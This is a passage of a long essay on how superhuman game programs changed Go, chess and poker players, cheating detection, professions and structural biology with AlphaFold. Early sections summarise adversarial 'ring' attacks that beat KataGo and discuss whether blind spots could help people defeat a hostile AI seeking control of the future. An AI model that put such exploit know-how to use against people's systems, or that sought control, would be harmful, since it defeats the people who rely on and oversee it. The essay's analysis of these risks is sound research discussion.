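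Commenters on the post argued that fortresses are rare and that the fault would not be hard to fix. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the program, and in the past better fortress detection had not strengthened the program enough to justify the extra complexity. The author agreed that this fault could probably be fixed but thought it reflected a deeper one, because an engine judges a position piece by piece while a person can judge it as a whole. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions.

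Stockfish beats every human player, though in some positions it understands chess no better than people do. Similarly, the author's main point is that an AI that outdid people at everything except the puzzles of ARC-AGI 2, a test that people find much easier than AI systems do, could still win a fight for control of the future.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a silly mistake proves a system harmless, but Stockfish is an example that favours the argument. Its opponents can seldom reach a fortress against its best play, and doing so usually earns them only a draw. KataGo's attackers could create a ring almost at will, and the ring won them the game. How much a gap in a system's understanding matters depends on whether opponents can reach it and what happens when they do.

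### Reliability and protection

Some people conclude from the Go results that a program can be better than people on average and still be unreliable. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes the stronger claim in its title, because strong human players beat the strongest programs. The 2022 programs did stop being better than people once people knew the trick, but the title would be misleading about ordinary play, in which nobody had come close to KataGo. Anyone who calls a program superhuman therefore needs to name the opponents they mean, and the matches that established the claim could only test the strategies that the players thought of.

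KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it every day, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who won with the ring before their attacker did, so someone who played KataGo in 2021 would have lost. This supports the opposite lesson, that a flaw does little to help ordinary opponents if exploiting it takes months of computing and a copy of the program.

Both lessons seem right, but for different situations. Companies that rely on an AI system have to worry about anyone who can practise against it, and Wang and colleagues mention financial trading and self-driving cars as areas where a similar failure could do serious harm. The difficulty of finding a flaw protects these companies only until somebody finds one, because others can then exploit it, as Pelrine did using only game records. People hoping to defeat a hostile system through its blind spots would be in a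 worse position, because they would need a copy or a very similar system to practise on, and the freedom to lose many times before the attempt that counted.

They would also need the system to stay the same. Every attacker in these experiments trained against a program that had stopped learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending with programs that keep learning while opponents look for their weaknesses, much as Libratus did during its poker match.

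## What players learned from the machines and what they add to them

Human players studied KataGo while its developers were correcting its blind spots. Shin Jin-seo and his rivals had trained with such programs for most of a decade when he beat KataGo with two extra stones in 2026. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentates on matches, thinks people would have struggled even with three stones without that training, according to The Korea Times. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee Sedol compares the gap in skill between himself and Shin to the distance between heaven and earth.

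Players' impressions of progress are hard to check, and Lee may be modest. But professionals have recorded their games move by move for generations, so researchers can use a modern program to grade decisions people made long before it existed.

### Grading seventy years of Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. PNAS, an American scientific journal, published the work in 2023. (The first author, Minkyu Shin, shares a surname with the Go champion.)

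The researchers gave each position to KataGo, which chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional actually played. They then calculated

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move leaves a 55% chance of winning and the player's move leaves 52%, the decision scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for every decision, or about 58 billion in all. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because their earlier work suggested that people learn from programs mainly during those moves.

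A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the archive, so games that depart from earlier play sooner score higher. Scientific American compares games that do this at moves 9 and 15, which would score 51 and 45. More than half of the games had a new sequence before move 10, and 99% had one by move 21.

Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and the first strong programs became available to the public. The calculation allows for differences between individual players, so the rise doesn't simply reflect stronger people joining the profession. Novelty rose at the same time, after drifting down as the growing archive made it harder to play something new.

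Shin and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of move had improved. The table gives the average quality of each kind, in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves from before the programs.

| Type of move | Before the programs | After the programs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

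Before superhuman Go programs appeared, new moves were worse than familiar ones, presumably because players had already found most of the good ideas within reach. Afterwards, new moves were nearly as good. This supports Shin and colleagues' view that programs led people to better ideas, but it doesn't show that novelty drove the overall improvement, a question they leave open. Each game has only one first new move among the 60 analyzed, so the extra gain on those moves accounts for only about 1% of the average rise. Novelty could also have helped indirectly, if good new openings led to positions that players handled better.

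### What the rise can and can't show

Shin and colleagues compared the years before the programs with the years after, and professionals were not randomly assigned to train with or without them. The comparison therefore can't separate the programs' effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Changes in time limits, in the mix of games in the archive or in how schools train young professionals could have produced part of the rise.

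A coincidence seems unlikely, since the quality of play had barely moved in more than six decades and then changed abruptly. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the programs helped, because AlphaGo's games inspired professionals before they could train with a comparable program, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the games from the effect of the training.

Using KataGo as the judge is also a problem, because it belongs to the same family as the programs that players study. If these programs share a mistaken preference, a player who copies it will get better grades without playing better. The ring attack proved that these programs do share some mistakes. Such mistakes seem to be rare in ordinary play, and KataGo is so much stronger than people that its grades are probably a good guide on average.

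In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how much professional Go players improved after a program called Leela became public in February 2017. They studied 750,990 moves from 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the release, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%.

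That improvement is large by human standards, but it can still leave people far behind the program. Suppose a professional in an even position loses 2.47 percentage points of winning chance on every move and the opponent makes no mistakes. The starting 50% would be gone after about 20 moves, or about 29 at the later rate of 1.71 points. This estimate is crude because mistakes lower the winning chance by less once a position is nearly lost.

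A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' data suggest programs had a minimal effect on human performance. That seems right if the aim is to catch up with the program, but too dismissive of a 30% reduction in losses among professionals, who had spent their lives trying to avoid such mistakes. The percentages also come from programs' estimates, and a half-point lead is worth less to a person than to a program because a person may easily lose it again.

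Choi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from avoiding large mistakes. They counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. After Leela's release, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and their worst mistake lowered their chance of winning by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before.

Players improved most early in the game, where the best move is hardest to identify without help and a program's advice is easiest to reuse. Young players gained more than older ones, and Choi and colleagues suggest this is because they are more open to the programs and better at using them. These differences make the before-and-after comparison more convincing, because a general change in professional Go would be less likely to produce them.

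### Practice partners and sources of ideas

A program can help a player without being stronger than the best people. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI: Evidence from chess computers* (2023) studies the chess computers that people could buy for home use from the late 1970s, when the machines were still far weaker than the best players. The computers reached different places at different times, so Gaessler and Piezunka could compare players who had access to one with players who did not yet. This is a better design than comparing players before and after a single date that affected everyone at once.

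Research found that the computers helped players who had few strong people to practise with. But they were an imperfect substitute for human partners, because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

The chess computers gave people more practice, and Go programs also showed them better moves than any teacher could. These benefits may go to different people, because practice partners matter most to players without a strong club nearby and new ideas may be most useful to players who can understand them.

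Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that top professionals changed their openings more than lower-ranked ones. They suggest this is because stronger players are better at working out why a program's moves are good, which the program doesn't explain, and because top players previously had nobody better to learn from. They contrast this with research, including their own on move quality, in which AI mostly helped weaker performers.

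The two findings are compatible, because a top player may adopt more of a program's moves but improve less, having had fewer mistakes to remove. Neither study shows that the best players improved the most.

### Openings grew more alike

Go players call a standard sequence of moves in a corner a *joseki*. Over centuries they collected hundreds, which they believed left both sides with equal chances. Choi and colleagues defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where play developed, and traced these patterns through professional games from 2003 to 2021.

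The most popular patterns before 2017 soon became rare. The most popular new pattern, which professionals had almost never played before, reached a share of 18.7%. By the program's estimates, the new patterns were also more evenly balanced than the old ones, so some exchanges that people had thought were fair had favoured one side.

Players' choices also converged. For about 15 years the four most common patterns had together made up 8–13% of the total, and afterwards they reached 37%. The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

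concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, which means the variety in professionals' play fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20. If 200 patterns were equally common, each would have a share of 0.005 and the index would be 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20 patterns, it would be 0.05.

The top tenth of players came to play more alike than the bottom tenth. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the top group's patterns and 52.6% of the bottom group's. Their shares in 2003 were 4.02% and 2.48%, but that comparison exaggerates the convergence, because the ten patterns were chosen for being popular later. The concentration index doesn't have this problem.

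Choi and colleagues had no comparison group either, which they acknowledge. They rely on the long stability of opening play before the programs.

This can be true even though Shin and colleagues found more novelty after 2016. They compared each game with everything that came before it, while Choi and colleagues measured how much players resembled one another in the same year. If everyone abandons an old opening for the same new one, both novelty and uniformity can rise. Shin and colleagues also compared the whole board, while Choi and colleagues compared one corner. Two games can share a corner sequence and still differ elsewhere within a few moves.

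Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that he found the repeated openings as tiring and painful to watch as fans did. His comment appears in Michelle Kim's reporting for MIT Technology Review, reprinted in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Lee Sedol compares the new way of playing to copying from an answer key.

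The same article reports that Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence", chooses the same move as the program 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players in a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go). This widely repeated figure shows that he resembles the program more than his rivals do. It can't show on its own that players have converged on the program, because it doesn't include how often they matched it before they trained with it.

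The older records suggest that matches with a program's first choice were always common. About 40% of the moves that Shin and colleagues graded matched KataGo's first choice, and 66 of the 71 years they covered came before AlphaGo beat Lee. That rate can't be compared directly with Shin Jin-seo's, because the researchers examined only the opening part of the game and may have used a different program from the League's. Many Go moves are also obvious, such as those that save a large group from capture. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because a position can have several moves of nearly equal value.

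Choi and colleagues found that Go professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which have too many possibilities to prepare for. 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* quotes an official of Korea's Go association who says that fights in the centre of the board have become more common. The official says that people can follow a program's plan only so far, and that the fighting often starts when they depart from it.

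### Prepared chess and hidden cards

Chess players had strong engines about a decade before Go players did, and their openings show a similar pattern. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs describes how leading players often make their first 10 to 20 moves from memory. Both sides have checked with an engine that the line leads to equality if neither makes a mistake.

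Draws have become more common in top-level chess. Engine preparation lets players avoid the early mistakes that once decided some games. All 12 slow games of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were drawn, and Carlsen won in faster tiebreak games. A single match is weak evidence of a trend, though, and two evenly matched, cautious players could draw for other reasons.

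Carlsen now promotes a format with randomly arranged starting pieces, which makes most memorised openings useless. Its organisers call it "freestyle chess", a name once used for tournaments in which people could consult engines.

Poker professionals also study with programs. A solver computes a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium for a given situation, and players practise until they can roughly reproduce it. Comparable evidence on how solvers changed professional play is thin and hard to collect, because the rules don't require players to show the cards they fold, and they usually don't. The record of a hand therefore often omits the losing player's cards, which researchers need to grade decisions.

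In many situations, a solver also doesn't recommend a single best move. It may bluff with a given hand 30% of the time and fold it otherwise, so both choices are correct. To measure what a player learned from a solver, researchers would have to compare how often the two bluff over thousands of similar hands. They would also need hands from before and after the player began using solvers, which poker sites and players have little reason to publish. The Go results therefore can't simply be extended to poker, even though professionals widely regard solvers as essential.

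### Copying and understanding

Players gain more from learning why a program's moves work than from memorising them, because memorised moves stop helping as soon as the opponent does something unexpected. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain their results by looking for improvement where memorisation should not help.

Go players' moves improved after 2016 even when the 40% that matched KataGo's choice were excluded. Their play also improved between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. They improved even on the move directly after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence should have run out.

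To test whether players' new moves were copied from programs, researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the archive and dated them just before the programs arrived. Moves copied from similar games would then no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests show that players weren't simply repeating the program's first choice, but they don't rule out less literal memorisation. Programs display several good moves for a position, so a player can remember the second or third. A corner sequence can also stay the same when the rest of the board differs. The long opening that Shin Jin-seo followed in his second game against KataGo was one of the programs' *joseki*, and Korea JoongAng Daily notes that a single deviation from such a sequence can badly damage a player's position. The finding about moves 21 to 50 is therefore weaker evidence than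 it appears, because a position can be new as a whole but familiar in the corner where the next move is played.

Professionals describe something between copying and understanding. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, says in the MIT Technology Review article that studying with KataGo is less about reasoning through each move than developing a gut feeling. The program shows her winning chances without explanations. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go studies at Myongji University, says that even top players have not yet worked out general principles behind the programs' moves. The computer scientist Nicholas Tomlin thinks people have learned only a small part of what they could.

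### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it directly to four top chess grandmasters. Lisa Schut and colleagues published the experiment in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers before it judges who is winning or picks a move. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts as directions in the space of these numbers. They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search had clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each pair, they looked for a weighting of the numbers that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one:

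weights · numbers for the preferred line ≥ weights · numbers for the rejected line

Suppose the network used only two numbers, and the preferred line led to (3, 1) while the rejected one led to (1, 1). A weighting of (1, 0) scores them 3 and 1, so the first number helps explain AlphaZero's choice and the second is irrelevant. The real network has thousands of numbers, and the researchers chose weightings that used as few of them as possible.

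Many directions found this way would be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions involving that concept. This removed concepts that couldn't be taught even to another program. They then compared each remaining concept with the patterns in AlphaZero's games and in human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games represented better.

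The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations for puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They received no explanation in words, because the researchers had no names for the concepts. Finally, they tried a new set, and all four did better than on the first.

The test with four grandmasters is more direct than the Go records, since the grandmasters had to apply an idea in positions they hadn't seen. But it is very small. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse by luck, all four would have improved one time in 16. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles for the same time, so practice or growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style could explain some of the gain. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero chose, so a grandmaster who predicted its moves would score well without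 necessarily playing stronger chess.

The experiment makes it plausible that people can learn some of the knowledge encoded in a superhuman program. It doesn't show how much of the program's strength they could acquire, or whether the lessons would last through a tournament.

### Playing with an engine

People can also consult the machine during a game instead of learning what it knows. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, organised a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each had a computer beside the board. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov later concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

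In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with engines did better than engines alone, including Hydra, a specialised chess machine that was among the strongest of its day. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had engines.

Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at directing the computers to examine particular positions deeply. He thought a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine. The economist Tyler Cowen later used freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model for how people might work alongside intelligent machines.

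Chess engines in 2005 made mistakes that people could correct. They misjudged some long-term features of a position, and different engines had different faults, so when two engines disagreed, a person could investigate and choose between their moves. Engines have since gained hundreds of rating points, which leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and makes it more likely that a person who overrules an engine is rejecting a good move.

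Correspondence chess is the nearest modern equivalent. Players send their moves over the internet and have days to consider each one, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Nearly all top-level games end in draws.

If chess is a draw with perfect play, two players with strong engines will mostly draw whether or not either adds anything to the engine's play. Frequent draws therefore don't prove that people have become irrelevant.

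### Testing the advice to defer

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a grandmaster using an engine can hardly do better than play its moves. Overruling the engine pays only if

chance of being right × gain when right > chance of being wrong × loss when wrong

If overruling the engine gains as much when the person is right as it loses when they are wrong, the person has to be right more than half the time to benefit. A player rated 700 points below the engine would rarely manage that across all their disagreements. But someone who overrules it only in blocked positions, where engines have misjudged fortresses, might be right often enough.

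The benefit would be almost impossible to see in results. Suppose a correspondence player overrules the engine once in 20 games, saving half a point two times out of three and losing half a point otherwise. That adds about 0.17 points per 20 games, or roughly 6 Elo points. If nine games in ten end in draws, it would take about 1,400 games, each of which can last more than a year, to distinguish this gain from chance.

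A fairer test would match a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal computing power and time, from lopsided openings that reduce draws. Correspondence tournaments can show which players use engines best, but not what a person adds to an engine, because every player has one. A person may also contribute by choosing the opening, the engine and the positions to analyze overnight, none of which requires finding better moves than the engine does.

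In Go, the advice to defer to the program has clearly been wrong against at least one opponent, KataGo. Kellin Pelrine's ring attack worked without computer help, so a person who knew the trick and had KataGo available for the rest of the game should have beaten KataGo playing alone. The person would have contributed knowledge of a flaw, which would lose its value as KataGo's training removed the flaw.

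People can also improve on an engine's advice when they face other people, who don't always find the best reply. Jacobs describes young grandmasters who choose a slightly inferior move because the opponent is unlikely to have studied it.

At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening that engines had long rated below the usual moves. Commentator Peter Leko, a former world championship challenger, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his replies at the board, and lost. The engine's first choice would probably have led into a line that both players had prepared.

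## What happened to the professions and the games

Praggnanandhaa could surprise his opponent because neither player had an engine at the board. Tournament players still compete without one almost three decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and people still pay to enter and watch tournaments. Go and poker professionals also still compete for money. It is harder to say how much the programs changed each game.

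### Chess after Deep Blue

Stafford uses chess to reassure people who expect AI to take their work. Chess clubs stayed open after 1997. He writes that more people play than ever, with particularly strong growth among young women, and that the world championship attracts more spectators than it used to, in the hall and online. He gives no figures, but the overall trend is hard to dispute. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. That total includes abandoned and duplicate accounts, so it is a poor guide to how many people play in a given week.

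Deep Blue probably had little to do with this growth, which was sharpest 23 years after the match, in 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, was attracting large audiences by streaming his games, and Chess.com ran a tournament for popular video game streamers who could barely play chess. That October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional American champion set in the 1950s and 1960s, long before engines mattered.

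Engines may have helped in smaller ways. Broadcasts now show an engine's evaluation beside the board, so a beginner can tell who is winning a grandmaster game. But their effect is hard to isolate, because the other causes came close together and we can't observe the years after 1997 without strong engines. The growth of chess shows that people don't necessarily lose interest in a game once machines play it better, though it is weak evidence that the machines made chess popular.

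### Keeping engines out

A phone can now beat the world chess champion, so tournament organisers have to stop players from consulting one. FIDE bans unapproved electronic devices from the playing venue, and larger events use metal detectors and delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice watching online can't help in time. In 2019, after an arbiter became suspicious, officials found that Igors Rausis, a Latvian-Czech grandmaster, had been using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

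Online, organisers rely much more on statistics. Suppose honest players at some level choose the engine's first move in half the positions where the choice isn't obvious. Over 200 such positions, an honest player would match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7. Matching it at least 130 times would be more than four standard deviations above the average, and would happen by luck about once in 70,000 tries. A site that flagged everyone who did so would flag about 14 of every million honest players it checked.

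A careful cheat is harder to catch. Consulting the engine three times in a game with 30 such positions adds 1.5 matches on average, well within the standard deviation of 2.7. At that rate, it would take about 50 games for the excess to reach four standard deviations. Real tests also measure how serious a player's mistakes are and how long each move takes, which improves detection, but no test can rule out occasional help.

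This uncertainty has also made professional players trust one another somewhat less, even in games where nobody used an engine. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com then reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, though it found no direct proof that he had cheated at the board. FIDE's ethics commission eventually fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving without a valid reason.

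### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after 24 years as a professional (American Go E-Journal, 2019). He said that becoming the best player would not put him at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (The Korea Times, 2019). In his farewell match, against the Korean program HanDol, he won the first game with a two-stone handicap and lost the next two, one of them without a handicap.

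He has given much the same explanation ever since. In June 2020 he said on television that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, as Kim Seul-gi reported in *Lee Sedol*. He was already using the answer-key comparison in March 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. In the 2026 MIT Technology Review feature that Griffin reprinted, he says that he learned Go as an art and that his reason for playing is gone.

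Lee Sedol gave his fullest account in an August 2026 interview with the Korean daily Financial News. He had wanted to advance Go technique and inspire people by showing where the game could go. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he felt he could no longer do this. He would still accept the AlphaGo match if he could go back to 2016, and regrets only that he prepared so little.

Lee knows his own motives best and has explained them consistently, but other things may have contributed. Top Go players are usually past their best by 36, and in 2016 he quarrelled with the players' association over money it deducted from prizes. A single retirement also can't show how AI affects a profession. Shin Jin-seo studies with the same programs and says AI gives him a reason to keep improving. At an anniversary event in April 2026, he said he had moved from a fighting style towards the program's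 approach, but that players should not give up their own style to play like it, according to Asia Today's *‘알파고 10년’, 기술과 인간의 경계*.

Lee calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI, but no tournament replaced him with a program, and sponsors kept paying people to play. He lost what made the job worthwhile to him, which employment figures would not measure.

Lee Se-dol has since taught at a university, designed board games and appeared on television. In October 2026 the Korean broadcaster KBS presented *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part series in which he tries manual jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. The producer timed it for the tenth anniversary of his match against AlphaGo, according to Lee Yoon-seo's *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (2026).

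### Learning without a master

Korean Go professionals once learned by living in a master's house, and later at schools run by well-known players. The best lesson was a game against a professional who then went through the moves with the student. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told 세계일보 that AI has completely changed this. Group study has gradually died out, and Sosohoe, a long-established research group of professionals, has declined.

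Go schools still exist, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* describes one in Seoul where about 30 trainees aged 11 to 19 combine practice games with AI study. Its head, the professional Ryu Dong-wan, worries that children who always get the answer quickly will stop thinking for themselves. A ten-year-old who won the junior division of a world youth tournament told the newspaper that he uses AI only to prepare openings before events, because he needs real-game experience more.

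A program also helps students less if they can't interpret its output. The leading Chinese amateur Hu Yuqing told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that AI is indispensable for amateurs of 6 dan and above (dan grades rise with strength) but of little use below 4 dan. It gives a winning chance, a points margin and a recommended move, which weaker players can memorise without understanding the reasons. Teachers therefore still have work, though of a different kind from before.

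The MIT Technology Review feature reports that AI has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. But in a July 2026 lecture, Lee said the gap had widened because top players use AI better, according to Seoul Shinmun. Neither gives a measurement. Both could be right about different parts of the game, since anyone can memorise an opening while the middle game still depends on judgement.

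The feature's strongest evidence that AI has widened access comes from women's Go. Nam Chi-hyung, the professor of Go studies, says that the best training used to happen in circles of top male players that women struggled to enter, and that AI has given women a much better training environment. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024, Kim Chae-young won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs as the only woman taking part. She says that checking men's games with AI showed her how often they made mistakes, which broke a psychological barrier.

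Nam's explanation is plausible, but two players' successes can't establish it. Choi was already the leading woman in Korea before AlphaGo appeared. *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Digital Watch's summary of the feature, reports that several women have reached major international finals, but the feature names only one.

Chess offers a possible check, because its players had strong engines earlier than Go players did. In *Article - AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, a 2026 thread that Srdja Matovic started on a computer chess forum, Uri Blass writes that the gap between men and women in chess has not narrowed. Another member suggests that Go had more to gain because its top teaching depended on living with a master. If so, AI helped women in Go by replacing access to teaching that men already had, and it would help less in a game where women faced other obstacles.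 Nobody in the thread offers data for either claim.

### Audiences and money in Go

Google reported at the time that tens of millions of people in China watched the 2016 match live and that sales of Go boards jumped in Korea. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024), on Google's site, that Go became even more popular in Korea afterwards. Google had an interest in a happy outcome, and a jump in sales during a famous match may not last.

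In a gloomier report from Korea, *Korea's First Go Car Parade*, a columnist in The Asia Business Daily complained in September 2023 that excitement over Shin's victory in the Ing Cup, a major international tournament, had faded too quickly. Earlier that year the same newspaper's *'The Glory' Song Hye-kyo, Meticulously Preparing Revenge While Playing Baduk* described new interest in the game, including from students, but the cause was a Netflix drama whose heroine plays Go. As with chess, a television series may have drawn more beginners to the game than any program has.

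Japan's figures are also a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for falling numbers of players. Survey-based estimates in the country's annual Leisure White Paper fell from more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s to fewer than three million by 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee.

Prize money gives a narrower view, but it shows that the best human players can earn money from machines. Shin received 150 million won for playing three games against KataGo in 2026, or 50 million per game, and another 100 million for winning two of them, plus a luxury car, according to The Korea Times. The champion of a Korean women's tournament earned 50 million won in a year for which the American Go E-Journal gives a total prize fund of 121 million won. Sponsors paid Shin because a person was playing the machine, and they could offer such a match to hardly anyone else.

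### Poker, where the opponent may be a program

Poker professionals quickly adopted solvers after PioSOLVER, one of the first that ordinary players could buy, came out in 2015. Live poker did not obviously suffer. The main event of the World Series of Poker had 10,043 entrants in 2023, after Libratus and Pluribus had both beaten professionals, which broke the record of 8,773 set in 2006. But entries also depend on the economy and the law, and US action against online poker sites in 2011 had cut off a common route into the event, so these totals don't show how much effect solvers had.

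Online poker players face a more direct problem because they can't see their opponents, who may be programs or people copying a solver's advice, which is called real-time assistance. A program doesn't need task superiority to make money online. If it wins 50 mbb a hand at tables with a $2 big blind, it earns 10 cents a hand, or $100 an hour before fees at 1,000 hands an hour across many tables. It can also play all night. The money comes from other players, so every undetected program makes the game worse for the casual players whose losses support the professionals.

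The sites ban both practices and look for signs of them, such as software running on the player's computer, unnaturally regular timing, or decisions that match a solver's too closely over thousands of hands. In 2019 partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts over about four months and seized more than $734,000. In 2020 GGPoker banned 13 players for real-time assistance, warned 40 others and confiscated about $1.2 million. These figures cover only the cases the sites caught and chose to publish. A rise could mean more cheating or better detection, and sites have reasons both to look vigilant and to avoid alarming their customers.

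Diplomacy has no comparable profession. Its players are mostly hobbyists, like those who faced Diplodocus. Cicero's release did not threaten anybody's income from the game, and so few people play it for money that it is not possible to tell whether audiences would prefer human players.

### What audiences pay for

Programs play each other constantly, and few people watch. Park Jung-sang, the Go commentator, says in the MIT Technology Review feature that such games are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to excite them. Stafford explains this by saying that people value the effort champions put into their skill and want to know who the best person is. Lee now holds a similar view. UNIST, the Korean university where he teaches, quotes him as saying that what matters is the person who created the game.

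Before the programs, a professional game gave spectators both the strongest play available and a contest between people. Programs made strong play available at almost no cost, but they did not replace the contest. They even made it better to watch, since television commentators use KataGo to show who is ahead, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*.

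This explanation works only if organisers can exclude machines. Chess federations can search players and delay broadcasts, while a poker site can only guess who is behind an account. Online poker players also want human opponents, but programs took some of the seats because players couldn't tell them from people.

People's interest in human performers matters less outside games. A company that orders a translation, or a hospital that wants a scan read, pays for the result and usually learns little about the person who produced it. If a program does the job well enough and costs less, no audience will object and no federation will ban it. Customers do care who does some other work, including live music and perhaps nursing or teaching, but the audience for human performance is limited. Tournament Go pays large sums to a few famous players and could not employ many people who had lost jobs elsewhere.

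Stafford points to a better guide, the economist David Autor's work on which part of a job a machine takes over. Cash registers did the adding up, the skilled part of a shop assistant's work, so more people could do the job, which pushed down its pay. If a machine takes over the routine part instead, the remaining expertise may become more valuable. Both effects are possible in Go teaching. A laptop can now find the best move, which used to require a professional, and this should lower the price of that service, but explaining the move to a weaker player is still difficult. Comparing teachers' earnings before and after 2016 would show which effect was larger, but 세계일보 and Kyunghyang Shinmun report only how teachers' habits changed, not what they earned.

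## What AlphaFold changed in laboratories

Autor's question about which part of a job a machine takes over also applies to structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins by experiment. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 and about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later it had published more than 200 million. Laboratories had solved about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that solving one can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

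AlphaFold is the only one of the five programs whose output people use outside the task itself. The protein shapes it predicts can help biologists explain diseases or design drugs, so this case can show how much else changes when a machine becomes better than people at a task.

### What a prediction leaves out

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. It relies heavily on related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein.

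AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, although many people described AlphaFold as solving protein folding. Hill and Stein recall a calculation that the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal made in 1969. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Proteins must therefore fold by a much shorter route.

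Proteins also change shape as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape. *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Austrian institute ISTA, explains that the program tends to give only the dominant shape of a protein that has several, and does not account for conditions that alter the shape locally. Researchers there are trying to correct this by guiding the program with experimental data.

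AlphaFold is also poor at predicting the effects of many single mutations. A sequence with one changed amino acid has almost the same related sequences as the original, so the program often predicts nearly the same shape, even if the change would stop the protein from folding properly.

### How large the errors are

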